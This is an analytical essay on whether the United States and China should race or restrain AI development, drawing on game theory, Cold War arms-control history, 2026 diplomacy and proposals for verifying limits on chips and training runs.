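Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 was a reason to cooperate with China. Many Americans had concluded from the release that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead might sensibly run, but two runners who start level would do better to call the race off.

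The same reasoning applies to the payoffs in the two games. The 2 for mutual racing could be the average of 5 for the winner and −1 for the loser, if each country is equally likely to win. A country with a chance w of winning can expect 6w − 1 from the race, so it would prefer the certain 4 from mutual restraint unless it were more than 83 percent sure of winning.

But both countries also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in a prisoner's dilemma. They race anyway because each is tempted to cheat, and a close race doesn't remove that temptation. A close race also makes a failure of restraint more dangerous, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when its rival is close behind.

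Goldstein and Salib make an exception for races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. The leader in such a race has good reason to run harder. They wrote before AI had visibly begun to speed up AI research. If that speedup now gives the leader momentum, their exception may apply to the United States.

One proposal is for the two countries to set up a joint AI laboratory, with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal shares of control and tax revenue. If the laboratory had the best models in the world, both countries would get them at the same time, and neither would have to watch the other's lesser projects so closely. This would deal with cheating better than a simple promise of restraint. But the laboratory would have to stay ahead of every private company in both countries, and the leading companies would have little reason to help it.

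### Action and reaction in the Cold War

In his September 1967 speech on deterrence, McNamara also argued that when either superpower built up its nuclear forces, or seemed likely to, the other was bound to respond. He called this an "action-reaction phenomenon". If the United States built a large missile defence, for example, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to overcome it, and both would have spent a great deal for nothing. If he was right, American restraint should have reduced the pressure on the Soviet Union to build up its own forces.

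The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this view in two 1974 articles in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" and "Rivals, but No 'Race'". He compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later built, and found that after the missile gap American officials had usually predicted too few Soviet missiles. American spending on strategic forces had also fallen in real terms. Both findings were hard to reconcile with a spiral in which each side overestimated the other's strength and spent ever more to match it.

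McNamara's own forecast supports Wohlstetter. He predicted that the Soviet Union would have 630 to 900 missiles in hardened silos in 1971. By then it had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles, most of them in silos, while the United States had frozen its own land-based force. In 1979 Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, said, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

But the American freeze was a poor test of restraint, because the number of American warheads kept rising, and a Soviet planner who counted them would have seen a large build-up. Wohlstetter's evidence shows that the Soviet Union was not simply copying American numbers, but it doesn't show how Soviet leaders would have responded to restraint they could recognise.

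Agreements the two sides could check did better. Under the 1972 treaty on missile defences, neither country built a nationwide defence before the United States withdrew in 2002. The Soviet Union did break the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American intelligence found it in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and took the radar down.

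Abraham and colleagues also mention the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of rivals choosing restraint. The convention is more useful as a warning than as a model, because it provides for no routine inspections and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme for about two decades after signing it. A germ laboratory is much easier to hide than a radar the size of a large building, so the prospects for restraint in AI depend partly on how easy a forbidden AI project would be to hide.

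Countries have sometimes returned restraint without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap or withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. But the Soviet Union was close to collapse, so the episode is weak evidence of how a confident and growing China would respond.

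### Beijing's reply to Amodei

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied to Amodei's first essay two days after he published it. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern it. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Between the essay and the ministry's reply, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

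Chinese commentators doubted that the offer was sincere. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies "want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, also published by the *Global Times*). Some American writers say the same about China. Dodge and Hochberg think that China favours arms control because it wants to slow everyone else down while it catches up (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). Each side suspects that the other values winning alone at 5, and that suspicion is enough to make both race, even if the true value for each is 3.

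Beijing's reply is only weak evidence that China would refuse mutual restraint, because Amodei had tied the slowdown to the American lead and paired it with chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what safety cooperation would look like with a country that is also cutting off its computing power. China would have more to respond to if the United States offered to ease some chip restrictions in exchange for limits that both sides could check.

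### The Trump–Xi talks

In late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

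Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China.

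The most specific commitment came out the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in a television interview that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and stressed that this had nothing to do with the two countries' competition in AI (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

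These details come from Bessent's spoken account, which is weaker evidence of a commitment than a text published by both governments would be. By comparison, the White House's written account of a November 2024 meeting between Xi and President Biden recorded their agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work. Written terms alone would not make compliance checkable, because an American observer cannot tell from outside whether a Chinese drone waits for a person's approval before it fires, and a software update could remove that step overnight.

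The channel for incidents may be more useful, because it could help stop a clash between automated forces from growing into a war. Both governments could benefit from it without trusting each other's promises. But none of the reported commitments limits chips, training or the abilities of either country's models. The talks are good evidence that Trump and Xi see some shared dangers, but they give very little reason to think either would accept a slower pace.

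### Can anyone count AI?

McNamara could set a fixed standard partly because satellites let him count Soviet missiles. Dodge and Hochberg argue that nobody can do the same for AI. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, a fraudulent email at noon and a protein design in the evening, and an inspector who counted equipment would notice no change. They think that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped as missiles can. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument.)

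They also expect China to cheat, because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They think the United States should instead deny China the inputs to AI for as long as it can, and they cite estimates that the main chokepoints, such as advanced chipmaking tools, will hold for five to ten years.

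Dodge and Hochberg are right that a treaty could not cover everything people do with AI. Their argument is weaker against a treaty that limited only the largest training runs, because these need many chips, which can be counted. Their own proposal relies on a few allied companies controlling the supply of advanced chips, which would also make the chips easier to track. They cite Chinese buyers getting around American controls as evidence that a treaty would be hard to enforce, but this is also evidence against their own policy.

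Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for checking compliance with an international agreement on AI. They conclude that inspectors would have to make sure known data centres obey the rules, track every new chip, and find chips that a country has hidden.

At a known data centre, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure the chips' electricity use and network traffic. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. If they were still unsure, they could have the power cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be technically sufficient, although engineers have not finished developing some of the methods.

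New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But Huawei's chips do not depend on TSMC in the same way, so inspectors would also need access to chip factories in China, and that access would become more important as Chinese production grew.

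Hidden chips are the hardest thing to check for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, by its cooling equipment. But a site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. If a government deliberately hid its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The roughly 80,000 chips that may have reached China through Malaysia would nearly fill a 100,000-chip site.

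How much a hidden site matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, a hidden site would reach those limits after:

| Limit on a training run | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
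|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Under the highest limit, a cheat would need either a very large site or a very long time, and spies and whistleblowers would have months to expose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chance of catching a cheat in time only has to exceed one third, which seems achievable under that limit. Under the lowest limit, the training run could be over before anyone noticed.

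Governments would probably have to keep lowering the limit, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing. A low limit would also be much harder to accept. Analysts believe OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so a ban at that level would cover the kinds of models companies have trained for years. Chip-based verification therefore looks most useful for a temporary agreement on the largest projects.

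Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on a single study of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also acknowledge that they don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's inspections, or what either should do after catching a violation. Detection would not deter violations if the other country then did nothing, as Dodge and Hochberg point out about Germany between the wars.

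### What inspectors would learn

Inspections also create a security problem. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals military secrets. Chinese officials might refuse to let Americans into a data centre that the Chinese military also used, even if China was obeying the agreement.

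Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could avoid most of this problem. They draw on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's finding that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from its civilian versions, and when the weapon is not an integral part of a country's economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would need exceptionally large data centres, and that no country's economy would depend on it yet. Countries could also keep the computers that train frontier models away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would see less.

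This argument was more convincing when it was written in 2024 than it is now. The same companies now build commercial models and work towards superintelligence, often in the same data centres. An inspector could measure the size of a training run but would find it much harder to tell which kind of project it belonged to. A limit on size would avoid that judgment, but it would also restrict useful commercial models.

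Inspections could also make the end of a race more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that reliable monitoring would calm both countries while AGI was far off, because each could see that the other was not about to release it. If monitoring later showed that one country was nearly ready, the other might rush out an unsafe system. A treaty would therefore need to specify what happens when a country approaches the limit, as well as when it passes it.

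### What the United States could do alone

Some of these measures need China's consent, and others do not:

| Task | What the United States could do without China | What would need China's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Use satellites, spies and sales records | Fly over Chinese sites, read electricity records |
| Track new chips | Register chips from American and allied suppliers | Inspect Chinese chip factories |
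| Check what chips are doing | Monitor American data centres | Put inspectors and meters in Chinese data centres |
| Slow development | Pace American companies for as long as the lead allows | Set a limit that binds both countries |
| Limit the damage if restraint fails | Harden networks and nuclear command systems | Run a crisis channel and share warnings of accidents |

The United States would still need help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to track chips. Congress and the president could take other measures in the middle column on their own. Those measures would be worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, because their benefits don't depend on what China does. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend is the clearest example, since it protects the country whether China holds back, races, or signs a treaty and then cheats.

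The United States could also make an offer that binds it only if China accepts, such as a limit on training runs that takes effect once both countries have admitted inspectors. In a trust dilemma, the offer could be enough to start mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, China might accept and then try to cheat, so the offer would be safe only if inspectors had a good chance of catching the cheating in time. Either way, the United States would risk little by making the offer, because American companies would not have to slow down until the inspectors were in place.

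The government could begin by using American data centres to test meters, cameras and methods for rerunning training jobs, and by letting Chinese experts examine the designs. The tests would show which methods work and how much they reveal about a company's secrets. This early work would also shorten the delay between signing an agreement and being able to check it, which matters a lot if the lead is only a few months.
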